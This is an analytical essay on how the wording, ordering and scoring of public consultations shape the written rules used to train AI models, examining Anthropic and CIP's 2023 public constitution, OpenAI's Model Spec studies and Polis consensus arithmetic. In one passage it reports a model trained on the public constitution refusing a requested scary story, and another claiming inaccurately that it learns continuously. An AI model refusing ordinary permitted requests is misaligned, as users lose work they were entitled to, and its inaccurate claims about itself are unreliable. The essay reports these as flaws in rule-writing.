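# How Much Public Input on AI Behavior Rules Depends on the Way It Is Asked

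## How public input becomes rules for an AI system, and what can distort it

Companies that build AI models write down how they want those models to behave, and some have asked members of the public what to include. A constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. Anthropic has trained its Claude models this way since 2023. Its 2026 version fits this definition only loosely, because Anthropic replaced the earlier list of standalone principles with long explanations of the values it wants and its reasons for them. It kept inflexible rules for a few high-stakes matters, such as help with biological weapons. Claude models use the text to generate training data, for instance by ranking possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on the results. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude.

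OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec combines hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, with defaults, which hold until a user or developer asks for something else. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for a point between the present and three months ahead, so new text may describe behavior that no model yet shows.

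OpenAI argues for public input on the grounds that a capable model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, but intelligence alone does not determine which tradeoffs to make between values. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) adds that no single person or institution should define ideal behavior for everyone, and that a model's defaults are powerful enough that the public should help shape them. In 2023, when the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) worked with Anthropic on a publicly written constitution, it made the more practical point that members of the public find written principles easier to understand and contribute to than older training methods.

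Some researchers are wary of using surveys to set rules for AI. In *Surveys Considered Harmful*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) note that surveys already shape AI companies' policies. They class surveys as "consultation", the fourth of eight rungs on Arnstein's ladder, a 1969 scale of citizen participation, and regard consultation as legitimate but insufficient alone. Their worry is largely about power. A narrower worry is about measurement, because the same people might have produced different rules if asked in another equally sensible way.

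### The stages of a process

A public input process is any organized way of asking members of the public how an AI system should behave, with the aim of informing its written rules. Formats vary a good deal. On Polis, an online platform, participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements and may add their own. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after its members read briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. CIP calls its own processes alignment assemblies. The same stages lie underneath all of these, and at each stage somebody makes a choice that could reasonably have gone another way. An invented candidate rule will serve to follow them: *the chatbot should answer questions about medication doses.*

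The organizers first choose participants. A random sample of adults and a panel of regular chatbot users would bring different experience to the dose rule, and asking for a "representative" group does not settle which to prefer. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys on AI; 14 claimed representative samples, and the papers used the term inconsistently. The organizers then write the questions or, on Polis, the seed statements, which they enter before participants arrive. In writing these, they decide whether to mention pharmacists, overdoses or people who cannot afford a doctor. In 38 of the 44 papers, participants gave no feedback on the survey design.

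Collecting answers requires choosing a task, such as voting on a statement, ranking sample replies or discussing the question in a group. Aggregation turns the answers into a score, which is usually compared with a cutoff. Someone then has to turn the result into a written rule. "Most participants want the chatbot to give doses" could become an unconditional permission, a permission with a mandatory warning, or a default that a hospital can switch off in its own app, and the votes may not show which of these participants wanted. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not check its final proposals with the participants whose answers had prompted them. Finally, the developer revises its document and trains or updates the model, which may still not fully follow the text.

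### Four effects that enter with the question

Survey researchers have long dealt with distortions that arise while people read and answer questions. Four of these distortions come up repeatedly below. All figures in the examples are invented.

A **framing effect** is a change in answers caused by describing the same choice in different words or drawing attention to different considerations. Suppose the chatbot gets 95 of every 100 dose questions right. When survey participants are told this, 70% want the chatbot to answer such questions. When they are told instead that it gets 5 in 100 wrong, only 55% do.

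An **order effect** is a change in answers caused by the sequence of questions, options, issues or speakers. Question order determines what a participant has already answered when they reach a given question. Someone who has just answered a question about accidental overdoses reaches the dose rule with overdoses in mind, while someone who has just answered one about villages without a doctor does not. Option order is the order of the answers listed under a single question. For example, "refuse" may get more votes at the top of the list than at the bottom. Survey researchers call this a response-order effect, which Krosnick and Alwin (1987) define as a change in answers to closed-ended questions when the order of the response options changes. The two effects are worth distinguishing because only an earlier question can give participants a reason for or against an answer.

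**Acquiescence** is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If 65% of participants agree that the chatbot should answer dose questions, and 50% of the same group agree that it should not answer them, then at least 15% agreed with both statements. An organizer who collects votes on one-sided statements will not notice this tendency unless some of the statements also appear in reversed form.

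A **default effect** is an advantage an option gains because it comes preset, is already in force, or counts as the answer when nobody chooses. For example, 75% of participants keep "answer with a warning" when it is already ticked on the form, but only 60% tick it when every box starts empty. OpenAI uses "defaults" to mean settings of the model, not of the questionnaire. A model default can still produce a default effect if a survey tells participants what the model currently does before asking what it should do.

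### When two wordings ask the same thing

Different answers to two versions of a question are a distortion only if the versions are equivalent. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of research on decisions and takes its standard, invariance, from theories of rational choice. Under this standard, a person's preference should not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or how the person is asked (procedure invariance).

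That leaves open who decides whether two descriptions are equivalent, and an organizer who favors a rule is a poor judge. Under a more workable test, a rewording is reasonable if informed people on both sides would accept it as asking the same thing. "95 right" and "5 wrong" pass, since each figure implies the other. "The chatbot should leave dose questions to pharmacists" fails as a rewording of "the chatbot should not answer dose questions". Someone who favors refusal may find the two interchangeable, but an opponent will object that the new sentence assumes the user can reach a pharmacist, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

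In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse describes asking ordinary Americans whether the federal government should act to desegregate public schools. He asked a separate sample of political elites a parallel question: if Congress voted for federal aid to public schools, should segregated schools receive it? He worded it to keep opinions about federal aid out of the answers, but several respondents said no because they opposed federal aid to any school, and 7% of the elite sample showed signs of departing from the question he intended. Counting their answers as views on segregation would have been wrong, however firmly they held their opinions.

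Question order poses a different problem for the test above. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) cites a Cold War experiment in which half the respondents were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, which most favored. In that half, 73% were then willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 37% in the other half. The question about communist reporters was the same for everyone, so by the test above the two results should be comparable. But the earlier question raised a fair point about reciprocity, and one could argue that 73% is the better-considered figure. I doubt that either order is neutral.

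### What it means when an answer changes

If a participant accepts the dose rule one week and rejects it the next, an organizer needs to know why. The person may never have had an opinion, may have formed a new one each time from different materials, or may have changed a firm view for a reason.

A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. Converse found the first evidence of non-attitudes in repeated interviews with the same Americans over four years. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews roughly two years apart, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Answers to one abstract question, on government versus private enterprise in areas like housing and electric power, almost perfectly fit a model in which some people never change their answer and everyone else answers at random. Answers to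 the other questions fit somewhat less well, and Converse suspected this was because a small number of people had really changed their minds.

If a share *s* of people have a fixed opinion and the rest flip a coin, the share who stay on the same side is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3. That would mean seven in ten respondents were guessing on the typical question, though this is only an illustration.

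Guesses split evenly between yes and no, so they pull every result toward 50% instead of canceling out. Suppose 30% of participants have no opinion on the dose rule and guess, while 80% of the rest support it. Measured support is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%, so a process with a 75% cutoff would drop the rule despite 80% support among people with an opinion.

Other political scientists objected that most people do have stable attitudes, but vague survey questions measure them badly. Converse partly answered this by showing that people who had brought up an issue on their own in interviews gave much steadier replies to the same questions, which suggests that the questions alone were not to blame. Zaller and Feldman found both accounts inadequate. By the objectors' own estimates, "measurement error" made up half or more of the variation in answers to typical attitude questions, and nobody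 had explained what the error consisted of.

They attribute this to ambivalence, arguing that most people hold reasons, or "considerations", on both sides of most issues. A survey question brings a few considerations to mind, especially any that recent events or earlier questions have made prominent, and the person answers from those. Zaller developed the idea in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* as the Receive-Accept-Sample model, in which people receive political messages, accept some of them, and later draw on a sample of what they have accepted. Someone might think that a chatbot could misread a decimal point, and also that it could help a parent at three in the morning. That person has an opinion of sorts, but their answer to the dose question will depend on which thought comes to mind first.

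This is close to what Slovic calls a **constructed preference**, one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. The response task can shape it as much as the wording can. In one experiment Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose the road-safety program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing number to make the two programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen that program. Related reversals in choices between gambles persisted despite economists' determined efforts, until researchers eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A public consultation can hardly reproduce those conditions.

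People whose answers change may have a weak preference rather than a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on human feedback in AI training, point out that someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. Asking in several reasonable ways seems better than discarding that person's answers, which would lose information, or taking a single answer at face value, which would overstate the preference.

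A **settled preference** exists before the question is asked and survives a reasonable rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues list its usual signs: it is stable over time, holds up across equivalent wordings, predicts what people do and fits with their related attitudes. In Converse's data, loyalty to a political party was a settled preference, far steadier than views on any policy. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) conceded that his book had understated the opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes, and that some strong opinions may not show up in polls. If a settled preference seems to flip between two versions of a question, the most likely cause is a misreading or a faulty question. If it changes over months, the person may have changed their mind.

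A survey can get stable answers and still measure the wrong thing. One participant may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues note that both could pass every consistency check while answering different questions. Their proposed checks are still useful for detecting other problems. Repeated questions can expose non-attitudes, varied wordings can expose constructed preferences, and random ordering can catch people who take the first acceptable answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also measured inconsistency in people's ratings of AI, and say that their framework applies to constitutional AI. Most of the older evidence comes from surveys on politics and choices between gambles. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Rules for chatbots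 fit that description for most people, though this is an inference from the theory and not a finding about any public input process.

### Individual answers, totals and rules

A result can be fragile at three levels: individual answers, totals, and the set of adopted rules. A change at one level does not necessarily mean a change at the next, although evidence of one is often cited as proof of the other.

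Zaller and Feldman report on 831 Americans who were asked in January 1980, and again in June, whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia or be tougher. Half of them gave an answer in a different category (cooperate, middle, tougher or unsure) the second time. The share in favor of cooperation barely changed, from 41% to 43%, because people moved in both directions. In the experiment on communist reporters, by contrast, the earlier question pushed respondents in one direction, and the total nearly doubled.

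A change in totals does not always change the rules. With a cutoff of 60%, the dose rule stays in if its support falls from 85% to 70%, but is removed if support falls from 61% to 59%. Rules can also change when the answers stay the same, if the organizer aggregates them differently. Polis offers a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies together the estimated probabilities of agreement in each opinion group. With two groups of equal size, if 60% of each agree with a statement, its score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a second statement, overall support is also 60%, but the score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The two statements would tie in a ranking by overall support, but the first would rank higher by GAC.

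The **flip rate** measures fragility at the level of rules. It is the share of candidate rules whose adoption changes when organizers run or analyze the process in another reasonable way. If there are *n* candidates, and *aᵢ* is 1 when the first version adopts rule *i* and 0 when it does not, with *bᵢ* the same for the second version, then

flip rate = (1/*n*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.

If 6 of 40 candidates change status, the flip rate is 15%.

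A long list of candidates with little chance of adoption makes the flip rate look small. Suppose a process adopts 40 of 200 statements, and a reworded version drops 10 of those and adopts 10 others. The flip rate is 20 in 200, or 10%, although a quarter of the original rules are gone. A second run with identical wording and a fresh sample would also flip some rules by chance. Only the excess over that baseline is evidence of a wording effect. The flip rate can only be calculated if both versions use the same list of candidates. On a platform where participants write their own statements, new seed statements may lead them to propose rules that nobody thought of the first time, and the organizer then has to decide whether to count those as flips.

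## What AI companies' processes asked, and how answers became rules

Two public input processes have gone from a question to a written rule and left a detailed public record. In 2023 Anthropic and CIP had Americans vote on short statements, and in 2025 OpenAI had people in 19 countries rank chatbot replies. These processes are the most direct evidence on where wording could matter. The organizers don't report giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups, so nobody knows how large the wording effects were. The records do show where the organizers chose between reasonable options, and in a few places they allow a rough check on whether the choice mattered.

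### How 1,127 suggestions became 75 principles

The 2023 process was one of CIP's alignment assemblies. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe a sample of 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance the sample by race because their survey company did not track it.

Two screening questions kept out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The organizers added the filter because pilots without it produced more spam, even when they tried to educate participants first. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is weak support, because having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than having recently read about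 and discussed generative AI. People who meet the higher bar may be more enthusiastic or more worried about the technology. The organizers could instead have admitted everyone and removed the spam afterward, since moderators were reviewing the submissions anyway.

The instructions opened with "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and listed only benign uses: giving people information, writing code and essays, and helping with scientific research. Instructions that also mentioned scams or dangerous advice would have been just as accurate, but according to Zaller and Feldman's account of how people answer surveys, they would have brought different considerations to mind. Participants also read that the rules came from "people like you", although the first rules in the system came from the organizers.

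Participants then voted on Polis, which the organizers had modified so that people could add statements only after casting 30 votes, or after voting on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The published counts are not quite consistent. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but the totals work out to 38, and the two opinion groups they report contain 1,094 people, more than the 1,002 who took part. Anyone repeating the analysis would first have to decide whose votes to count.

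Moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275. Their criteria, set in advance, excluded duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant material, and statements too garbled to understand. They rewrote statements where they could. They also removed some ideas as unworkable, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. But whether an AI should report its users is a question about its behavior, and another moderator might have let people vote on it. The moderators' reason is also weaker now that AI agents can send email.

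The organizers ranked the 275 statements by GAC, a Polis score that is higher for statements that people across opinion groups agree with. They then worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. They matched that number because they had not modified the training method and thought it more likely to work on a text of similar length and density. The length of the company's document therefore determined how much of the public's input was included. The effective cutoff was a GAC of 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues name several alternatives, such as keeping every statement and weighting it by its score, or matching the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution instead of the number of ideas. That constitution has 58 principles, so the second alternative would presumably have produced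 a shorter list.

Three people then merged similar statements by hand, working separately and settling disagreements by consensus, which left 75 principles. They wanted to keep an idea from counting more in training just because several participants had submitted it, but repetition can also be a sign of importance. They reduced ten statements about objectivity and bias to four principles, while Anthropic's constitution, the comparison document, kept its repetitions, including six uses of "harmless". Participants did not vote on the merged sentences.

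In the final step, the organizers turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but under the new wording, the more respectful response wins even if both are respectful enough. A person can want a respectful chatbot without wanting the most respectful reply every time.

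Two examples from Huang and colleagues suggest what can go wrong. Under one principle, the model should choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. Someone who votes against a scary AI is probably thinking of the AI's manner, not of scary stories. Under another principle, the model should choose the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the models whether they could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The other model answered, more accurately, that its initial training had fixed what it knew.

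### Whether the seed statements mattered

The organizers wrote 21 seed statements because pilots without them had left participants confused and produced out-of-scope suggestions. Seven drew directly on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues call the selection "inherently subjective" but think the seeds probably didn't make a material difference, because there were 275 statements by the end and only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds.

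The published lists show that at least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the public constitution, some almost word for word and others merged with a participant's statement. These include five of the seven seeds that Anthropic's constitution inspired. The table traces four of those five, with the closest wording in Anthropic's constitution on the left.

| Anthropic's constitution | Seed statement | Public constitution |
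|---|---|---|
| "least threatening or aggressive" | "should not be threatening or aggressive" | "least threatening or aggressive" |
| opposes "torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment" | "should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" | "least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty" |
| "universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination" | "freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination" | "freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination" |
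| "less of an overall threat to humanity" | "shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity" | "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity" |

The principle in the first row came from the company, and the public returned it word for word. Huang and colleagues describe the public constitution as largely "self-generated", except for one principle modeled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The table suggests more exceptions. For example, the human rights principle in the third row came from a seed based on Anthropic's constitution, which drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

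This doesn't prove that the seeds changed the outcome. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) passed, which is no better than the rest, since the cutoff lay just above the median and somewhat under half of all statements would have passed. Participants might also have come up with the same rules unaided. The organizers merged five of the nine seeds with similar statements from the list. For example, they merged the seed about being as helpful as possible with "AI should help the human as much as they possibly can". The other four, on aggression, human rights, torture and confidence in one's information, were included without being merged.

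Even this evidence is ambiguous. Participants had to vote before they could write, and the earliest had little except seeds to vote on, so the similar statements may repeat the seeds. But moderators deleted duplicates, so if a participant independently wrote that the AI should not be aggressive, the statement may have been removed because a seed already covered the point. In that case there would still have been such a rule without the seed, but in the participant's words.

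The argument about early voters also covers only one way a seed can have influence. Early participants may imitate the seeds, and later participants may imitate those early statements. The organizers wanted some imitation, since they supplied the seeds to show what a suitable statement looked like. Their claim that the seeds made no material difference may be right, but counting how many people saw the seeds cannot establish it. Testing the claim would require assigning participants at random to two separate consultations with different seeds and comparing the resulting rules.

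### Whether the format favored positive rules

More than half of the public constitution's principles encourage good behavior, such as being friendly or creative, while Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on discouraging bad behavior. Huang and colleagues treat this as a difference between what the public and the company wanted, but the agree/disagree format may also have contributed.

Acquiescence alone explains the difference poorly. Someone inclined to agree will agree both that the AI should be kind and that it should not be cruel, which raises both statements equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Misreading is a more plausible explanation. A participant who dislikes aggression may see "the AI should not be aggressive" and press "disagree" to express that dislike. Such mistakes would lower support for negative rules but not for positive ones. The difference could also have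 arisen before voting, if participants wrote more positive rules when the instructions asked them to add any "good rule" that was missing.

The seeds offer a small test for a bias toward positive wording, because the organizers labeled most of them as promoting desired behavior or avoiding undesired behavior. Six of the nine "avoid" seeds reached the constitution, compared with three of the eleven "promote" seeds, which is the reverse of what such a bias would produce. However, six of the "promote" seeds were deliberately controversial, such as one on prioritizing the needs of marginalized communities, and all six failed. Without the controversial seeds, six of eight "avoid" seeds and three of five "promote" seeds reached the constitution, and those numbers are too small to support a conclusion. A better check would sort all 275 statements into positive and negative and compare their scores.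 If the positive ones scored no higher, the voting format was not responsible.

Acquiescence is a more serious problem for the study's finding on polarization. Huang and colleagues measured polarization on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when votes split evenly. The median statement scored 0.25, which they read as a sign of common ground. But a habit of pressing "agree" would also lower the score of any statement that most people already liked. Two of the seed statements are nearly a reversed pair. One would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus between the opinion groups. The researchers released the anonymized votes, so anyone could count the participants who saw both statements and agreed with both, which would be a rare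 measurement of acquiescence in an actual rule-writing process.

### What the two trained models show

Huang and colleagues trained two models in the same way, with the same random seeds, changing only the constitution. The models scored about equally on a test of general knowledge and language (72.3% for the public constitution, 72.4% for Anthropic's) and on grade-school math (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful and rated the Anthropic version slightly more harmless, though that difference was barely statistically significant.

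On a standard test of social bias, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits a public principle about accessibility that Anthropic's constitution lacked. The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. It also answered contentious factual questions more readily. For example, it explained that the moon landings were real, while the other model replied that it had no view. Two of the researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often the models diverge in ordinary use.

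A different constitution can therefore produce a somewhat different model. This comparison does not test robustness to rewording, because the two constitutions had different authors and differ in subject matter and repetition as well as phrasing. A robustness test would need to ask the same public in two ways, produce a constitution from each, and repeat the first version to produce a third constitution as a baseline.

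Similar benchmark scores would not answer the question either, because the tests are probably not sensitive enough to detect the loss of a few principles. By the researchers' count, the two constitutions share only about half their concepts, yet most of the scores barely differ.

The researchers describe their choices in selecting, merging and rewording statements as "researcher degrees of freedom" and recommend that future work test how much these choices affect the results. They also acknowledge that participants saw no examples of model behavior, could not discuss the statements with one another and never had to choose between conflicting principles.

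### Ranking replies instead of voting on rules

In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI gave the public two weeks to comment on objectives, rules and defaults it had already written. It then ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

In a study OpenAI published in August 2025, participants read examples of behavior but no rules. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people, a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree about the ideal response. For every prompt, they ranked four replies, explained the ranking, scored a set of ready-made grading criteria and wrote some of their own. Participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their native language.

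This avoids one weakness of Collective Constitutional AI, because participants could see what they were choosing, but it gives the organizer more control over the options. OpenAI selected the prompts, which it acknowledges shaped the feedback. For each prompt, it also generated three replies to represent a range of realistic opinions and took a fourth from GPT-4o, one of its existing models. For example, if the question is whether a chatbot should give medication doses, and three replies refuse while one gives the dose, participants can show whether they want an answer. If one reply refuses and three give the dose with different warnings, participants can also show which warning they want, so only this second set could lead to a rule about warnings.

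Participants also judged each case in isolation. OpenAI gives the example that they ranked replies to requests for erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. It would also have been reasonable to raise those concerns in the task, and doing so might have produced different rankings.

To turn rankings into rules, OpenAI first built the Model Spec Ranker, an AI model that ranked the same four replies according to the Spec. Where its ranking differed greatly from the participants', the Spec's text might need to change. The company then drafted changes by two methods. In the automated method, a model read the disagreements, proposed edits to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations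 supported them.

The two methods did not find all the same rules. The researcher concluded that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. The participants and the wording were the same, so whether this became a candidate rule depended on the method of analysis. By contrast, two versions of the automated method, one processing conversations in large batches and the other one at a time, produced largely overlapping proposals. OpenAI gives no counts for either comparison, so a flip rate can't be calculated.

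### The existing Spec as the default

Collective Constitutional AI started almost from scratch, so a rule needed support to be included, and a subject that nobody raised got no rule. OpenAI started with a Spec that was already in force. A passage changed only if participants' rankings conflicted with the ranker's, a person or model turned the conflict into a proposal, and OpenAI's reviewers accepted it. The reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the data could not show, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher levels of authority.

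This differs from the default effect of a pre-ticked box, because most of the existing text's advantage came after participants had answered. They did not see the Spec, so its wording could not attract them, although the GPT-4o reply may have felt familiar to those who used ChatGPT.

Professional advice shows how much the starting point can matter. Anthropic's constitution included a rule that the model should avoid giving an impression of medical authority. A similar seed statement in 2023, that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, including medical advice, was left out of the public constitution. If the organizers had started from Anthropic's text and looked for reasons to change it, they might well have kept the medical rule given the same votes. Any rule with middling support is likely to be left out if organizers start from scratch and kept if they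 start from a text that already includes it.

There are good reasons to favor the existing text, since a thousand people's reactions to isolated examples are weak grounds for removing a safeguard, and users benefit from rules that do not change with every survey. But a process that favors the existing text will tend to produce few changes, almost regardless of what the public thinks.

### What 80% agreement means

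OpenAI's main result is that participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, as seems likely, a ranker that guessed would agree with participants on half of the six pairs in each set of four. This baseline could be much higher, depending on the replies. If one of the four were so poor that every participant and the ranker put it last, they would agree on three of the six pairs. Guessing on the other three would bring the average to 4.5 out of 6, or 75%. OpenAI tried to have the replies reflect realistic differences of opinion, so the real baseline is probably lower, but the 80% is hard to interpret without knowing it.

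A natural baseline is the same AI model ranking the replies without the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so it may agree with people for reasons that have little to do with the Spec. If it reached 78% agreement without the Spec, the Spec would explain very little of that agreement.

The figure also does not mean that 80% of participants endorse the Spec, or that participants endorse 80% of its rules, because OpenAI asked them neither question. Differences in agreement between topics are more informative, because the ranker and the task stayed the same, although the prompts changed. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A different set of prompts or replies seems most likely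 to affect the rules on those topics.

### Which changes reached the Spec

Versions of the Spec from before and after the study show what changed, though not always why. In April, OpenAI (2025) allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a particular politician, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a specific person or group. By October 27, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead allowed political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, with the same condition. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, lists this among the changes OpenAI adopted. Yet the two versions seem to permit the same requests, and both include the same example of an acceptable speech for an election candidate.

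Two other additions match the study's themes. The October version has a new example in which the model should agree to write a paragraph criticizing "conversion therapy", which fits the finding about pseudoscience. In that version, the model should also respond supportively when context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, even if the user has not stated an intention. This is close to the proposal that the researcher found and the automated method missed. The new passages have no note of their origin, so their connection to the study is an inference. OpenAI also made many unrelated edits in the same months, such as rewriting flat refusals so that they offer the user an alternative.

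According to OwnYourAI, many participants favored allowing more tailored political content, and a large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI declined the first proposal because of the risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale, and postponed the second until it had done more work on safeguards. The October Spec kept both restrictions. It moved the rule on erotica from "platform" to "system" level, where OpenAI can vary a rule by product or by the user's age, but no evidence links that change to the study.

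The changes that can plausibly be linked to the study mostly clarify the text or add to it, and OpenAI adopted neither of the two proposals that would have loosened an important restriction. This makes it harder to claim that the resulting rules are robust to question wording. If a different wording had cut support for tailored political content from 70% to 50%, the Spec would have been the same, because OpenAI would have declined the proposal either way. A low flip rate could therefore mean that the public's preferences are firm or that those preferences have little effect on the rules.

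OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to get the "ground truth" on a proposed rule is to go back and ask people about the rule and its effects on the model's behavior. It did not do this for its final proposals. Participants who wanted more tailored political content might not recognize the new sentence about broad audiences as a response to their views.

### What has followed

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was investing in public feedback mechanisms, including collective alignment. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of updates, alongside internal problems, changes in policy, and new capabilities and products. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for August 18, 2026 list several revisions, including guidance on relationships with teenage users and on questions with false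 premises, but mention no public consultation behind them. CIP has moved on to the Global Dialogues, recurring international surveys that cover attitudes to AI more broadly than any one model's rules. AI companies have also sponsored deliberative polls.

Collective Constitutional AI is still unusual in how much of its wording is public, including the screening questions, the instructions, all 21 seeds and the statements that the organizers merged. OpenAI also released its participants' responses. Outsiders can therefore redo much of the analysis, using a different cutoff for Collective Constitutional AI or a different ranking model for OpenAI's process. But finding out how the same people would have answered a differently worded question would take a new experiment.

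## How small shifts in answers change which rules are adopted

Nobody knows how much different wording would have changed the answers in Anthropic and CIP's 2023 process. But the published scoring method, cutoff and vote totals are enough to calculate how large a shift in the answers would have changed which rules were adopted.

### How Polis scores a statement

The 2023 organizers ranked statements by GAC, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues defined in *Polis* (2021). For a statement *s* and opinion groups *g*,

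GAC(*s*) = Π P(agree | *g*, *s*),

where Π means multiplying the probabilities for all groups. Polis has to estimate those probabilities from votes. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a note by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, the estimate for each group is

(*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2),

where *A* is the number of "agree" votes and *N* is the number of all votes the group cast on the statement. The added 1 and 2 prevent division by zero and set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted.

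The GAC formula adds one agree vote and one non-agree vote to each group's count, which lowers the scores of popular statements that have few votes. If 63 of 70 voters agree in each of two groups, GAC is (64/72)² = 0.79. If 9 of 10 agree in each group, which is also 90%, GAC is (10/12)² = 0.69, below the 2023 cutoff of 0.723. A good rule that a participant adds late in a consultation could therefore fail for lack of votes.

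*N* also appears to include "pass" votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement. Suppose 60 people agree, 4 disagree and 6 pass in each of two groups. GAC is then (61/72)² = 0.72, just under the cutoff. Leaving out the passes would raise it to (61/66)² = 0.85. A rule about doses that used the word "contraindications" might fail because people were unsure what the word meant, even if hardly anyone opposed the rule.

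The instructions also matter for this reason. Suppose 10% of each group have no opinion and 90% of the rest agree with a rule. If those without an opinion guess, and half of them agree by chance, total agreement is 86% and GAC is 0.74. If the instructions encourage them to pass instead, agreement is 81% and GAC is 0.66, so the rule would not be adopted even though the answers are more honest.

### What two percentage points can do

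A statement with 86% agreement in one group and 85% in the other has a GAC of 0.86 × 0.85 = 0.731, so it passes. If agreement is two percentage points lower in each group, the GAC is 0.84 × 0.83 = 0.697, and the statement fails. Around this level, each point lost in both groups lowers GAC by about 0.017.

The number of groups matters even more. If 85% of every group agree, the score is 0.7225 with two groups, just below the cutoff of 0.723, and 0.614 with three. To reach the cutoff, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each of two groups, 90% in each of three, or 92% in each of four. Splitting one group in two can therefore remove a rule without anyone changing a vote. The 2023 votes formed two groups, but The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the groups. Records of other consultations, discussed below, show that the number of groups is unstable.

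Many statements also scored close to the cutoff. Huang and colleagues report a median GAC of 0.70 and a maximum of 0.96, so half of the 275 statements scored within a range of 0.26. If they were evenly spread, there would be about five statements in every 0.01. A two-point change in agreement would then have been enough to reject about 18 adopted statements or to adopt a similar number of rejected ones.

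The even spread is an assumption. A cutoff near the median is fragile only if many scores lie close to it. Huang and colleagues plot the distribution but do not say how many statements lie near the cutoff, though these could be counted from the released votes.

### Sampling error at the cutoff

A different sample of Americans would also have produced somewhat different scores. With two groups, the standard error of GAC is approximately

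√[*p₂*² × *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₁*² × *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*],

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares who agree in each group and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of votes. The 38,252 votes work out to 139 per statement, or about 70 per group if the groups voted equally often. This is an illustration, since the actual counts differ between statements and groups. With 70 votes and 85% agreement in each group, the standard error is about 0.05. A 95% interval around a score of 0.72 would run from roughly 0.62 to 0.82.

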